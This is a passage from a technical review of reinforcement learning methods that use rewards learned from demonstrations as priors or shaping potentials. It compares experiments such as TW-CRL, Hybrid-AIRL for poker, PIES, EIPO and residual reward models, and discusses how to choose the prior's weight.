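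Sikchi and colleagues describe the rewards learned by f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL as very similar, with both rising away from the start, so there is little reason to expect one to guide exploration better than the other. The rewards from GAIL, f-MAX and AIRL changed very smoothly across the room, which Sikchi and colleagues take as a sign that these methods did not recover the stationary reward exactly. They may be right, but smoothness does not make a reward less useful as a potential. A reward that rises smoothly towards the far corner would guide exploration well, while an almost level one would give hardly any guidance.

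The result shows that a prior can keep an agent from getting stuck at decoys, but the test favoured this prior because the real goal lies where the prior is highest. The test could easily be made harder by swapping the goal with one of the decoys. The prior would then lead the agent to a corner worth 0.1, and the agent would have to leave it for a corner with a lower potential. A goal close to the start would be harder still. Without such controls, we can't tell whether the prior helps with exploration in general or only hints at where this particular goal is. A hand-written potential equal to the distance from the start might have worked just as well.

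The shaping term left over at the end of a fixed-length episode may also have favoured the far corner. Training agents on the shaping term alone would show how much of the success comes from it.

Learning the prior also took a lot of experience. Sikchi and colleagues trained SAC for ten episodes in each of 800 rounds of reward learning, or 8,000 episodes, about 30 times as many as the agent then had for the task. They sampled another 1,000 trajectories in every round to estimate the agent's density. This much training makes sense if the prior is used for many tasks in the same room, but the experiment includes only one. For a single goal, the fairer comparison would give SAC without a prior the same total experience.

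### Potentials learned from a person's demonstrations

Suay and colleagues had already tested learned potentials in 2016, with demonstrations from a person. They used relative entropy IRL, which needs no model of the dynamics, to learn a reward that is a weighted sum of state features. They tried two ways of using this reward.

*Static* shaping uses the learned reward as the potential, as Ni and colleagues did. *Dynamic* shaping trains a second table of action values, Φ(s, a), on the negative of the learned reward R, and uses that table as the potential while it is still changing. Once the table has converged, it satisfies

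Φ(s, a) = −R(s) + γΦ(s', a')

on average, so the shaping term γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals R(s). Dynamic shaping is thus a roundabout way of adding the learned reward directly. Suay and colleagues rely on the invariance guarantee, but with a potential that depends on actions, it holds only if the agent adds Φ(s, a) back to its estimates when it chooses an action. Their description includes no such step.

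Their first task was a maze one unit wide, in which each move covers 0.02 units. The reward is -1 for every move, -10 for hitting a wall and +10 for reaching the goal. An episode ends at the goal or after 6,000 moves. One of the researchers recorded ten deliberately imperfect demonstrations, which took 338 moves on average. The second task was a version of the video game Super Mario Bros., with a new random level in every episode. The agent gains 1,024 points for finishing a level and loses 512 for dying, with smaller rewards for coins and enemies. It receives 27 variables as input, mostly about nearby enemies and obstacles, and chooses among 12 actions.

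Suay and colleagues compared five learners, one of which had no demonstrations. Another used similarity shaping, an earlier method that skips IRL and gives a high potential to actions that resemble demonstrated ones. A third used Human-Agent Transfer, which condenses the demonstrations into rules and uses these to set the agent's initial value estimates. The maze results are averages over 25 trials and the Mario results over 10.

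| Learner | Maze: return in first episode | Maze: total over 150 episodes | Maze: episodes to pass the demonstrator | Mario: total over 20,000 episodes | Mario: episodes to pass the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −3,730 | −151,526 | 110 | 20.1 million | 11,000 |
| Static IRL shaping | −7,973 | −93,592 | 90 | 22.3 million | 10,000 |
| Dynamic IRL shaping | −3,494 | about −113,000 | 115 | 25.7 million | 4,000 |
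| Similarity shaping | −324 | −159,635 | 136 | 22.3 million | 12,000 |
| Human-Agent Transfer | −165 | −150,141 | 135 | 13.3 million | never |

In the maze, static shaping cut the total penalty during learning by 38%, although its first episodes were the worst of any method, with a return of −7,973. The penalty for moving can't exceed 6,000 in one episode, so the agent must have hit walls roughly 200 times or more. A potential that is linear in the agent's two coordinates would cause this, because it slopes in the same direction everywhere, even where a wall is in the way. The agent then learned from the task reward to go around the walls. Similarity shaping began near the demonstrator's average return of −327.5 and Human-Agent Transfer began well above it, but both got worse as the agents explored and ended with no clear advantage over learning without demonstrations.

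By the last episode, the five learners' returns in the maze did not differ significantly, which fits the invariance theorem for shaping. The learners also did much better than the demonstrator. The final return with static shaping, −166, corresponds to a route of about 176 moves, roughly half as long as the demonstrated routes. An agent trained on the learned reward alone would have had no reason to prefer the shorter route unless that route happened to earn more of the learned reward.

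Static shaping did less well in Mario, where it collected the same total reward as similarity shaping, so IRL gained nothing over comparing states with the demonstrations directly. Dynamic shaping did much better and passed the demonstrator in well under half as many episodes as any other method. Suay and colleagues suggest that this is because its second value table generalises across the many game states. It may also have done better because it gave the learned reward more weight. Both methods used the same scale, but with Mario's discount factor of 0.9, a reward that an agent collects on every step is worth up to ten times as much when added directly as when used once as a potential. In the maze, Suay and colleagues had multiplied the shaping rewards of both methods by 100.

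Suay and colleagues also varied the length of the demonstrations, keeping ten of them but cutting each to its first 100, 500 or 953 observations. Dynamic shaping collected significantly more total reward with longer demonstrations, but its final performance did not change significantly. A demonstration of 100 observations covers only the start of a level, so a prior learned from it can give little guidance about the rest.

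Resilience to imperfect demonstrations may be a better reason to use IRL than faster learning. *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues) tested three simpler tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. It found that similarity-based shaping speeds up learning by capturing local detail, whereas IRL-based shaping can be more resilient to bad demonstrations. The IRL reward is a weighted sum of features, which can't reproduce every odd detour in the demonstrations and so captures what they have in common.

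These tasks are only moderately hard to explore. Learning without demonstrations eventually succeeded in both, and neither has a decoy goal that would stop the agent from searching for a better one. They show that a learned potential can save time, which is a weaker result than helping an agent find a goal it would otherwise miss.

### Learning from failed attempts

Successful demonstrations rarely show what to avoid. In *TW-CRL*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study *trap states*, which an agent can't leave and from which it can't reach the goal. For example, a robot pushing an object to a target enters a trap state when it knocks the object off the table. The environment gives no penalty at that moment, so the agent may keep failing in the same way.

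TW-CRL learns its reward from successful and failed trajectories. Each state in a trajectory receives a label that depends on how late it occurs. With T steps in total, the weight at step t is

w(t) = 1 − [ 1 − (eᵏᵗ − 1) / (eᵏᵀ − 1) ]ᵗ

where k sets how sharply the weight rises (the original paper writes α for k). The formula comes from a model of a failed run in which the risk of falling into a trap grows exponentially with time. The weight approximates the chance that the agent is already in the trap by step t. With k = 0.1 and T = 100, it is 0.03 at step 30, 0.29 at step 50 and 0.97 at step 70.

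A state in a successful trajectory gets the label +w(t), and a state in a failed one gets −w(t). A network learns to predict these labels by minimising squared error. Near the goal, most labels are close to 1, and in a trap most are close to −1. Early states have labels near zero in both cases, so the agent is free to try a different route. Constant labels of +1 and −1 would reward the entire demonstrated path and penalise the harmless early states of every failed attempt.

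Training starts with successful demonstrations only. The agent trains on the learned reward with TD3, which, like SAC, reuses stored experience. The agent's new trajectories, both successes and failures, then go into the data for the next version of the reward. The learned reward replaces the task reward, but the labels still contain the essential part of the task reward, which is whether each attempt succeeded.

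Li and colleagues compared TW-CRL with six other methods on eight tasks. The six were GAIL, AIRL, maximum-entropy IRL, MERIT (a recent IRL method), ICRL (which uses imperfect demonstrations) and SASR (which adjusts rewards according to past success rates). Each reported score is the final return averaged over five runs.

| Task | TW-CRL | Best other method | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 273.1 | 208.2 (AIRL) | 138.6 | 208.2 |
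| Maze with traps, version 1 | 253.1 | 196.3 (SASR) | 159.1 | 160.2 |
| Maze with traps, version 2 | 201.3 | 113.9 (GAIL) | 113.9 | 49.0 |
| Car in a valley | 94.2 | 94.0 (SASR) | 91.8 | 93.9 |
| Humanoid standing up | 144.7 | 135.4 (MERIT) | 121.3 | 134.8 |
| Ant | 24.3 | 18.7 (AIRL) | 15.2 | 18.7 |
| Robot arm, reaching | −6.0 | −6.0 (maximum entropy) | −46.5 | −10.8 |
| Robot arm, pushing | −34.9 | −76.1 (MERIT) | −99.0 | −97.4 |

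TW-CRL's lead is largest in tasks where a single mistake can be irreversible, such as pushing and the second maze with traps. In reaching, where the arm can correct a wrong movement, maximum-entropy IRL did as well as TW-CRL. Maps of the learned rewards in the first trap maze point to the same explanation. GAIL, AIRL and maximum-entropy IRL gave high rewards only to states on the demonstrated path and did not mark the traps. SASR and TW-CRL did mark them, and TW-CRL's agents could also take a shortcut that none of the 35 demonstrations showed.

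Part of TW-CRL's advantage over GAIL and AIRL comes from extra information about which of the agent's attempts succeeded. Li and colleagues also ran TW-CRL with only successful or only failed trajectories. Both versions learned more slowly than the full method and ended slightly lower, but they still beat TD3 without demonstrations. The gap was wider in the second trap maze. Replacing the time weights with constant labels also slowed learning and lowered the final return more in the second maze than in the first.

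Another test comes close to changing the task by varying where the goal can appear. The demonstrations in the first trap maze all ended in one grid cell, but during training the goal could appear in one cell, in three cells or anywhere in the maze. As the number of possible locations grew, TW-CRL's return fell from 253 to 240 to 221, SASR's from 196 to 151 to 123, and GAIL's from 159 to 60 to 55. This is good evidence that TW-CRL adapts to new goals. It is weaker evidence about a frozen prior, because TW-CRL kept updating the reward with successful attempts at those goals.

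The same labels could deal with decoys. In the point-mass room, a trip that ended at a decoy would count as a failure, and the reward at that corner would fall. For tasks without a clear success signal, Li and colleagues suggest counting a trajectory as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. The threshold would have to be higher than the return from reaching a decoy, or the method would learn to seek decoys out. TW-CRL also treats the last state of every failed attempt as a likely trap, so if an agent runs out of time just short of the goal, the reward there falls until enough successful attempts outweigh the failure.

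### Poker and a valley

Poker has sparse rewards because players learn what their decisions were worth only when a hand ends, and luck affects the result. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) learned a reward for two-player limit hold'em from more than a million decisions recorded in online games played by strong amateurs and professionals. The data omit folding, because players who fold never reveal their cards.

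The researchers first tried AIRL with a reward that depends on the state and action, then added two components. The first trains the policy partly to copy the expert's actions, so that it becomes competent sooner. As a result, the discriminator soon receives little except good play and has no bad play to compare it with. The second component therefore adds random noise to the agent's actions before the discriminator receives them, with a lot of noise for some samples and little for others. This gives the discriminator a range of good and bad actions until the end of training, which addresses the coverage problem that weakened other frozen rewards.

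Silue and colleagues then trained new agents with deep Q-learning (DQN), which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. The finished learned rewards again replaced the task reward. Each new agent played against a DQN agent trained on the game's payoffs, in a million simulated tournaments over 20 seeds. The results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand.

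| Reward used in training | Result against an agent trained on payoffs |
|---|---|
| Hybrid-AIRL | +96 ± 14 |
| AIRL | −693 ± 34 |

(Figures after ± are standard errors.)

Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable, so the reward from Hybrid-AIRL was a better training signal than the payoffs. The reward from AIRL was much worse than the sparse signal it was supposed to improve on. The AIRL agents did little better than a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses only the compulsory bets, which average three quarters of a big blind, or 750 on this scale. However, the DQN agents learned by playing against an opponent that acts at random, so the result does not show that either of them plays poker well.

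This experiment did not add the learned reward to the payoffs. Hybrid-AIRL's reward would probably have worked as a prior, since it guided agents well by itself. AIRL's reward would have needed a weight small enough for the payoffs to override its misleading guidance. Because both rewards depend on the action, neither could serve as an ordinary potential over states.

A simpler task, MountainCar, shows more clearly how a learned reward can mislead an agent. A weak car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right. It can't drive straight up, so it has to roll back and forth to build up speed. Silue and colleagues mapped which action each learned reward favours at every position and speed. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right, towards the goal, and coasting was never the action it rewarded most. New agents trained on it never learned to swing back and forth. Hybrid-AIRL's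 reward favoured different actions at different positions and speeds, and agents trained on it reached the top.

Silue and colleagues note that the copying weight that produces the best first agent may not produce the best reward for training a new one, which is similar to the earlier retraining results. In MountainCar, a weight of about 0.1 worked well for the first agent. A weight of 1 removed the competition between agent and discriminator and left no useful reward.

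Successes on tasks such as MountainCar call for some caution because the episode ends when the car reaches the top. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, such endings give away a lot of information about the true reward and can make tests of learned rewards deeply misleading. For example, a reward of −1 on every step contains no information about the valley, yet an agent that maximises it should get out as fast as possible to end the episode. Fixed-length episodes, as in the point-mass room, avoid this problem but create the problem with the leftover shaping term.

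### When a prior helps the search

The experiments suggest that a prior helps only if it covers the route the agent needs to take, rises along that route towards the real goal, and does not rank a decoy above that goal.

A corridor of 11 cells shows how much each condition can matter. A decoy is at the left end and the goal is at the right end, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either one. The agent starts three steps from the decoy and seven from the goal. In this example, it has not yet found any task reward, and the prior makes it step uphill 60% of the time and downhill 40%. Where the prior is level, or equally steep on both sides, the agent moves at random. The table gives the chance that it reaches the goal before the decoy.

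| Shape of the prior | Goal reached first |
|---|---|
| No prior | 30% |
| Rises all the way to the goal | 72% |
| Rises for three cells towards the goal, then stays level | 65% |
| Rises for three cells towards the goal, then falls | 55% |
| Rises away from the start in both directions | 43% |
| Rises all the way to the decoy | 4% |

A prior that covers less than half the route still gives most of the benefit in this example, because it gets the agent away from the decoy. One that peaks too early helps less, and the 55% figure is for unlimited time. With a time limit, the agent would spend many episodes wandering around the peak. The prior in the fifth row resembles the point-mass prior, which also rises in every direction away from the start. The fifth-row prior helps only a little in the corridor, because its slope leads equally to both ends. In the room, the point-mass prior also helped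 because it was higher at the far corner than at the decoys.

A reward that points straight at the goal can fail when the route first leads away from it. AIRL's reward in MountainCar failed for this reason. A potential for that task has to depend on the car's speed as well as its position, so that swinging backwards can count as progress. Static shaping in Suay and colleagues' maze had a milder form of the same problem. It pushed the agent into walls, but the agent could still find its way around them because shaping only influenced the search and the task reward stayed in force.

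Demonstrations of the new task usually make a prior rise towards the right goal, because the expert has been there. In the maze, Mario and poker experiments, the demonstrations showed the same task that the new agents had to learn. A prior from a different task lacks this advantage. For example, if delivery drivers stopped at several shops, a reward learned from their routes may peak at each shop. For a new agent that had to reach only one of them, the other peaks would be decoys. The point-mass experiment learned its prior without knowledge of the goal, but then placed the goal at the prior's peak. None of these experiments tests a frozen prior from one task in a new task where the prior ranks decoys above the goal.

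Failed attempts are the most direct way to repair such a prior, since they show which of its peaks don't lead to the goal. An experimenter can also check for the problem before the main training by training an agent on the prior alone in the new environment and recording where it ends up. If the agent settles where the task reward is small, the prior has its own decoy goal.

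## Choosing the weight of the prior

A prior that leads to the right place can still fail if its weight λ is wrong. Under direct addition, an agent with λ near zero explores as if it had no prior. With a large λ, it pursues the prior instead of the task, like the agent whose best policy was to stay at its start once λ exceeded 0.18. There may be no useful range of λ between these extremes.

Shaping doesn't change the task's optimal policy for any λ, but a large λ can still ruin learning. Ni and colleagues limit their reward network's output to between −10 and 10. If a potential uses that whole range and λ is 1, the agent's value estimates must span about 20 units, while reaching the goal adds only 1. A network that estimates values to within 5% of the range can then make errors as large as the task reward.

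The guidance from shaping also fades. If the agent finds no task reward, its value estimates gradually come to offset the potential, until every action in a state looks equally good again. Shaping has to bring the agent to the task reward before that happens. A prior added directly to the reward, however, keeps its influence for as long as it remains there.

### Why the same λ can be strong or weak

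The effect of λ depends on the entropy temperature α. Suppose the prior rises by 0.1 per cell towards the goal in the 11-cell corridor with a decoy three steps to the left and the goal seven steps to the right. If an agent has not yet learned any values and considers only the immediate shaping reward, its odds of stepping towards the goal are about exp(0.2λ/α).

| λ/α | Steps towards the goal | Goal reached before the decoy |
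|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 34% |
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 71% |
| 5 | 73% | 95% |

A λ of 0.2 therefore helps a lot when α = 0.1 but hardly at all when α = 1, so Ni and colleagues varied both in their point-mass heatmap.

Multiplying the learned reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so the reward's scale matters too. Ni and colleagues had to tune such a scale for f-MAX, even without a task reward. They used 0.2 for three of the simulated robots and 2.0 for HalfCheetah, with α at 0.2 for all four. They also changed other settings for HalfCheetah, so the robot alone may not explain the tenfold difference.

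Automatic temperature tuning makes λ and α depend on each other. Suppose an agent faces two junctions equally often, each with two actions. The actions differ only in the prior's term at the first junction, by λ, and only in task reward at the second, by 1. If tuning holds the average entropy at 0.33 and λ is 1, the agent takes the better action 90% of the time at both junctions. If λ is 10, tuning raises α from 0.46 to 1.5 to keep the same average entropy. The agent then follows the prior almost every time at the first junction, but takes the action with the higher task reward only 66% of the time at the second.

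A weight that suits one task can also be wrong for another task with the same prior. The threshold of 0.18 was for a goal ten steps away. If the goal is 200 steps away and γ is still 0.99, its discounted value at the start falls from 0.904 to 0.134, and staying put becomes optimal at a λ of about 0.03.

### The scale and offset of a potential

Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko derive limits on the weight of a shaping term in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a Q-learner's first updates, which should make the agent more likely to enter the goal and less likely to end the episode anywhere else. Suppose the goal pays 1, all other steps pay 0 and all estimates start at zero. With shaping, entering the goal from state s gives 1 − λr_prior(s), which should be positive, and ending elsewhere gives −λr_prior(s), which should be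 negative. Together, these conditions require

0 < λ r_prior(s) < 1

A learned reward that ranges from −10 to 10 violates both limits at λ = 1. Adding slightly more than 10 to the reward and setting λ just below 0.05 would satisfy both. The limits concern only the speed of early learning.

Some problems remain at any λ. In a 25 by 25 grid, suppose the potential Φ rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, 48 steps away. With γ = 0.95, a correct step earns a positive shaping reward only while Φ is below about 0.4. After that, discounting takes away more than the step adds, so the agent is penalized for approaching the goal. Changing λ affects the size of the penalty but not its sign. Müller and Kudenko replace Φ with 32 to the power of Φ, which grows by about 7% per step here, enough to outweigh the 5% discount.

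They also adjust the offset. Subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every non-final state adds b to the reward of every step except the last. They recommend

b = (1 − γ) Q₀ − r_step

where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r_step is the task reward for an ordinary step. In the grid with a goal reward of 1, they tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the recommended offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps.

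When the task instead gave a reward of −1 per step, the recommended offset worked in some runs and failed in others. With starting estimates of zero, the offset lowers the potential by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere, including at the time limit. Some agents kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

The offset also mattered for DQN agents. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential in MountainCar, where each step gives a reward of −1. The agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. The formula also gives b = 1 if the starting estimates are near zero. Demonstrations don't determine the offset of a state-only reward, so an experimenter using such a reward as a potential can choose the offset that suits the learner.

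### A permanent share for the prior

In character animation, the prior usually keeps a fixed share of the reward. *AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors, trains simulated characters on

r = w_task r_task + w_style r_style

The task reward specifies what the character should do, such as reaching a target. The style reward, which comes from a discriminator trained on recorded movements, specifies how the character should move. The designer cares about both, so the prior is meant to change the optimal policy.

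The weights then determine how much task reward makes up for a loss of style reward. Suppose walking earns a character a task reward of 0.6 and a style reward of 0.9 per step, and hopping earns 1.0 and 0.4. With equal weights, walking earns more in total. If the weights add up to 1, hopping earns more once the task weight exceeds about 0.56.

*AMP* can use one style reward for several tasks because it doesn't depend on the character's goal. But a discriminator's scores can change as it trains, so a fixed weight doesn't guarantee a fixed influence. The score-matching motion priors in *ExpertGen*, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid retraining by using a frozen diffusion model. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) gives their reward for a short movement x as

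r_prior(x) = exp( −(κ/|K|) Σₖ eₖ(x)/μₖ )

Here eₖ is the model's error in predicting the noise added at level k, μₖ is the running mean of that error, K is a set of three noise levels, and κ sets the scale. Because the reward always lies between 0 and 1, a weight chosen for one set of movements is easier to reuse for another than it would be with an unbounded reward.

The running means can still make the reward drift if they keep updating on the agent's movements. With κ = 1, a movement whose error is half the mean earns a reward of 0.61. If the agent improves until the mean falls to that error, the same movement earns 0.37. *LYRIC* (2026), a system for simulated characters that handle objects, estimates these statistics in a warm-up phase before the policy starts to change. It gives the task and motion rewards equal weights of 0.5.

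A single weight can't correct a prior that favours the wrong movements in some situations, because lowering the weight also weakens the prior in situations where it favours the right ones. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* keeps the diffusion model frozen and trains a small additional network on the recorded movements most relevant to the current context.

### A weight that falls to zero

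If the prior is only meant to help the search, the experimenter can phase it out. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this after identifying an error in an earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice. Suay and colleagues' dynamic shaping uses the same construction as that earlier method.

Behboudian and colleagues prove that starting the potential at zero is not enough to preserve the optimal policy, contrary to the original argument. The agent must also add the current potential back to its estimates, a step missing from Suay and colleagues' description. Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a two-by-two grid with advice that led away from the goal. Without the correction, agents did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The correction fixed this, but agents with good advice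 then learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task reward alone:

1. Learn action values Q(s, a) from the task reward.
2. Learn separate action values Q_prior(s, a) from the prior reward.
3. In episode e, take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + λₑ Q_prior(s, a), apart from occasional random moves.

In episode e, PIES sets the weight to λₑ = max(0, 1 − (e − 1)/C), so it falls from 1 to 0 over C episodes. The original paper writes ξ for this weight. Because the task estimates never include the prior reward, the agent has nothing to unlearn when λ reaches 0. If an experimenter instead adds the prior reward directly to the task reward and reduces λ over time, old prior rewards stay in the estimates until new experience replaces them. PIES can also use a prior reward that depends on actions, such as one from GAIL's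 discriminator.

PIES agents found the optimal policy in the small grid even with bad advice, and good advice made them learn faster than agents without advice. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C according to the quality of the advice, which an experimenter with a new prior doesn't know in advance. In the small grid, the best value of C they tried was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. With good advice, it was 100 in a larger grid and 200 for balancing a pole. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also argues that a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and drop good advice too early.

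The guarantee also applies only with unlimited training and exploration. In a task with decoys, if λ reaches zero before the agent has found the real goal, the agent has only its task estimates to guide it, and these may lead it to a decoy.

### A weight set by task performance

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight during training according to how much task reward the agent earns. Their prior is a *novelty bonus*, which rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. They suggest that the method could also work for other additional rewards, but they did not test it with any learned from demonstrations.

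Their method, EIPO, trains two policies. The *task policy* maximises the task reward alone. The *mixed policy* maximises the task reward plus the bonus, on condition that it earns as much task reward as the best possible task policy. Since nobody knows that maximum, EIPO uses the current task policy as a stand-in. It then turns the condition into a reward for the mixed policy:

(1 + m) r_task + r_bonus

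The multiplier m, which the original paper calls α, sets the balance. Dividing by 1 + m shows that the bonus has an effective weight of 1/(1 + m), so m = 0 gives a weight of 1 and m = 9 gives 0.1. After each phase of training the mixed policy, EIPO updates m:

m ← m − β [ task return of mixed policy − task return of task policy ]

where β is a step size. If the bonus costs the agent task reward, m rises and the bonus loses weight. EIPO estimates the difference from a single policy's trajectories at a time, assuming that the two policies are similar.

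Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with PPO on 61 Atari games, using at least five seeds per game. An agent with a fixed bonus weight had a 49% chance of scoring higher than an agent without the bonus, so on average the bonus did not help. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the agent without the bonus and a 59% chance of beating an agent whose bonus weight declined on a fixed schedule.

They then searched for the best fixed weight on a selection of games, but no weight consistently helped. When the scaled bonus was about as large as the task reward, scores rose substantially in *James Bond* and fell in *Yars' Revenge*. EIPO did better than the fixed weights even when those were tuned for each game, which suggests that the best weight changes during training. The bonus's weight fell over time in most games, but in *Carnival* it rose near the end, and the score jumped.

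The results are less clear for games that are hard to explore. On games where the bonus helps, EIPO's average normalised score was 436, against 427 for a fixed bonus with normalised task rewards, and the confidence intervals were wide. EIPO's gains were less consistent with another novelty bonus and the same settings, so the starting value of m and the step size may need tuning for each kind of prior.

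Decoys could also make the constraint work badly, because the task policy is a good standard only if it has found more than a decoy. If it has settled on a decoy worth 0.1, a mixed policy that leaves the decoy to explore earns less at first, so m rises and the prior loses weight when the agent needs it most.

### Trading bias for a shorter horizon

Long delays between actions and rewards make learning slow. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the delay with a *heuristic* h(s), a guess at the optimal value of each state. The agent solves a modified task:

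r'(s, a) = r_task(s, a) + λγ E[h(s')]

γ' = (1 − λ)γ

The weight λ used here is one minus their λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the original task, while at λ = 1 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. With γ = 0.99, a λ of 0.05 reduces the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ'), from 100 steps to about 17.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall in return is the sum of two terms. *Regret* measures how badly the agent solves the modified task, which is usually easier when the horizon is short. *Bias* measures the cost of solving the modified task instead of the original one. If h is within ε of the optimal value everywhere, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

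( (1 − γ') / (1 − γ) )² ε

With γ = 0.99, that is about 35ε at λ = 0.05 and 2,550ε at λ = 0.5. This is a worst case, but it explains why λ should start small unless h is accurate, and why it should fall as the agent gathers experience. The theorem applies to tasks that never end, where adding a constant to h changes neither term.

A good heuristic has to rank states correctly. In a chain of ten cells, Cheng and colleagues compared the value functions of a random policy and a short-sighted one. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its value function followed the same trend as the optimal one. With a weight of 0.5, the random policy's value function led the agent to the optimal policy, while the short-sighted policy's did not. According to the theory, cautious estimates are also better, because an agent seeks out states that the heuristic overvalues. For a prior learned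 from demonstrations, this means giving low values to states that the data don't cover.

In simulated robot tasks with 30 seeds each, the method generally sped up SAC. The gain was small on HalfCheetah, and on a swimming robot the agent may have settled on a worse policy. On the one-legged Hopper, the best weight stayed close to 0.05 throughout training, and lowering it below 0.02 hurt performance.

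In the same experiments, ordinary shaping with the same heuristics did worse than SAC with no prior. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because shaping changes the scale of the values, which SAC is sensitive to. But they tuned the starting weight and schedule of their own method for every task and heuristic, and describe no such tuning for shaping. In the sparse reaching task, the heuristic included −100 times the distance to the goal, so a movement of 0.01 units changed the potential by 1, as much as the task reward for one step. Shaping with a smaller λ might have done better.

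To use a frozen IRL reward in this method, the experimenter first has to estimate a value function from it.

### Correcting the prior instead of weighting it

The methods so far change how much the prior counts. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the prior frozen and learn a correction:

r(s, a) = r_prior(s, a) + r_corr(s, a, r_prior(s, a))

A neural network learns the correction from preferences, which take the place of a task reward. A script with access to the true reward compares pairs of 50-step clips, and training adjusts the correction so that the total reward agrees with the script's choices. A SAC agent trains on the total reward and supplies new clips.

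One of their priors is a frozen AIRL reward, learned from 50 demonstrations for most tasks. The others are a simple hand-written reward and one written by GPT-5. On a simulated button-pressing task, training the AIRL reward further on preferences gave a success rate of only 20%, because the network almost stopped learning after the objective changed. Keeping the reward frozen and adding a correction gave 100%.

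With all three priors, agents learned faster than with PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward from preferences alone. AIRL was slightly weaker than the other priors on the manipulation tasks where the agent observes object positions directly. It also performed poorly with few preferences per update, which Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues attribute to its limited coverage. It showed a similar weakness on the button task when preference labels were wrong. The table shows success rates.

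| Preference labels | No prior | Hand-written | GPT-5 | Frozen AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, mostly on close comparisons | 71.8% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 86.6% |
| 10% wrong | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% wrong | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

(The first row adds the priors to PEBBLE and the other two rows to another preference method, MRN.)

When the agents worked from camera images, AIRL was the best prior, and agents that used it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. This was partly because the new agent also received AIRL's image-processing network. When Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues gave the same network to the other agents, those with hand-written and GPT-5 priors overtook the AIRL agents, though the AIRL agents still learned quickly. Trials with human judges and a physical robot arm used only hand-written priors.

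The correction can overcome a prior that rewards the wrong behavior. When the hand-written reward was negated, agents still reached 100% success at pressing the button. On a door-unlocking task, however, the negated prior made them learn more slowly than agents trained with PEBBLE.

The scale of the prior still acts as a weight, although Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues say that their approach avoids tuning one. The correction can range only from −1 to 1, so it can reverse a prior that varies by less than 2 but not one that ranges from −10 to 10. The hand-written rewards were probably small enough to reverse, since they were based on distances of at most about 1. Cao and colleagues describe the normalisation of the priors in two ways. According to the main text, they shift and rescale every prior to a standard deviation of 1. According to the appendix, they only shrink priors that vary more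 than that, which leaves small priors small and easier for the correction to overrule.

### What to know before choosing a method

Residual rewards are the only method above that has been tried with a frozen AIRL reward, and the demonstrations in those tests showed the same task the new agent had to learn. When the prior comes from a different task, the choice of method depends on what the experimenter already knows and which error would do the most damage.

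| Method | What the experimenter must know or choose | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping with adjusted scale and offset | Size of the task rewards, the learner's starting estimates, and where episodes end | A changed optimal policy and misleading first updates |
| Fixed mixture | How much task reward to give up for expert-like behaviour | Completing the task in an unwanted way |
| Decaying weight (PIES) | How many episodes the prior deserves to influence | A bad prior that distorts the final policy |
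| Task constraint (EIPO) | Starting multiplier and step size, and whether the task policy can get past decoys | A prior that costs the agent task reward |
| Heuristic guidance | A value function that ranks states well, and a starting weight and schedule | Slow learning when rewards come late |
| Residual reward | A source of mostly correct preferences, and a prior small enough to correct | A prior that is wrong in some or all states |
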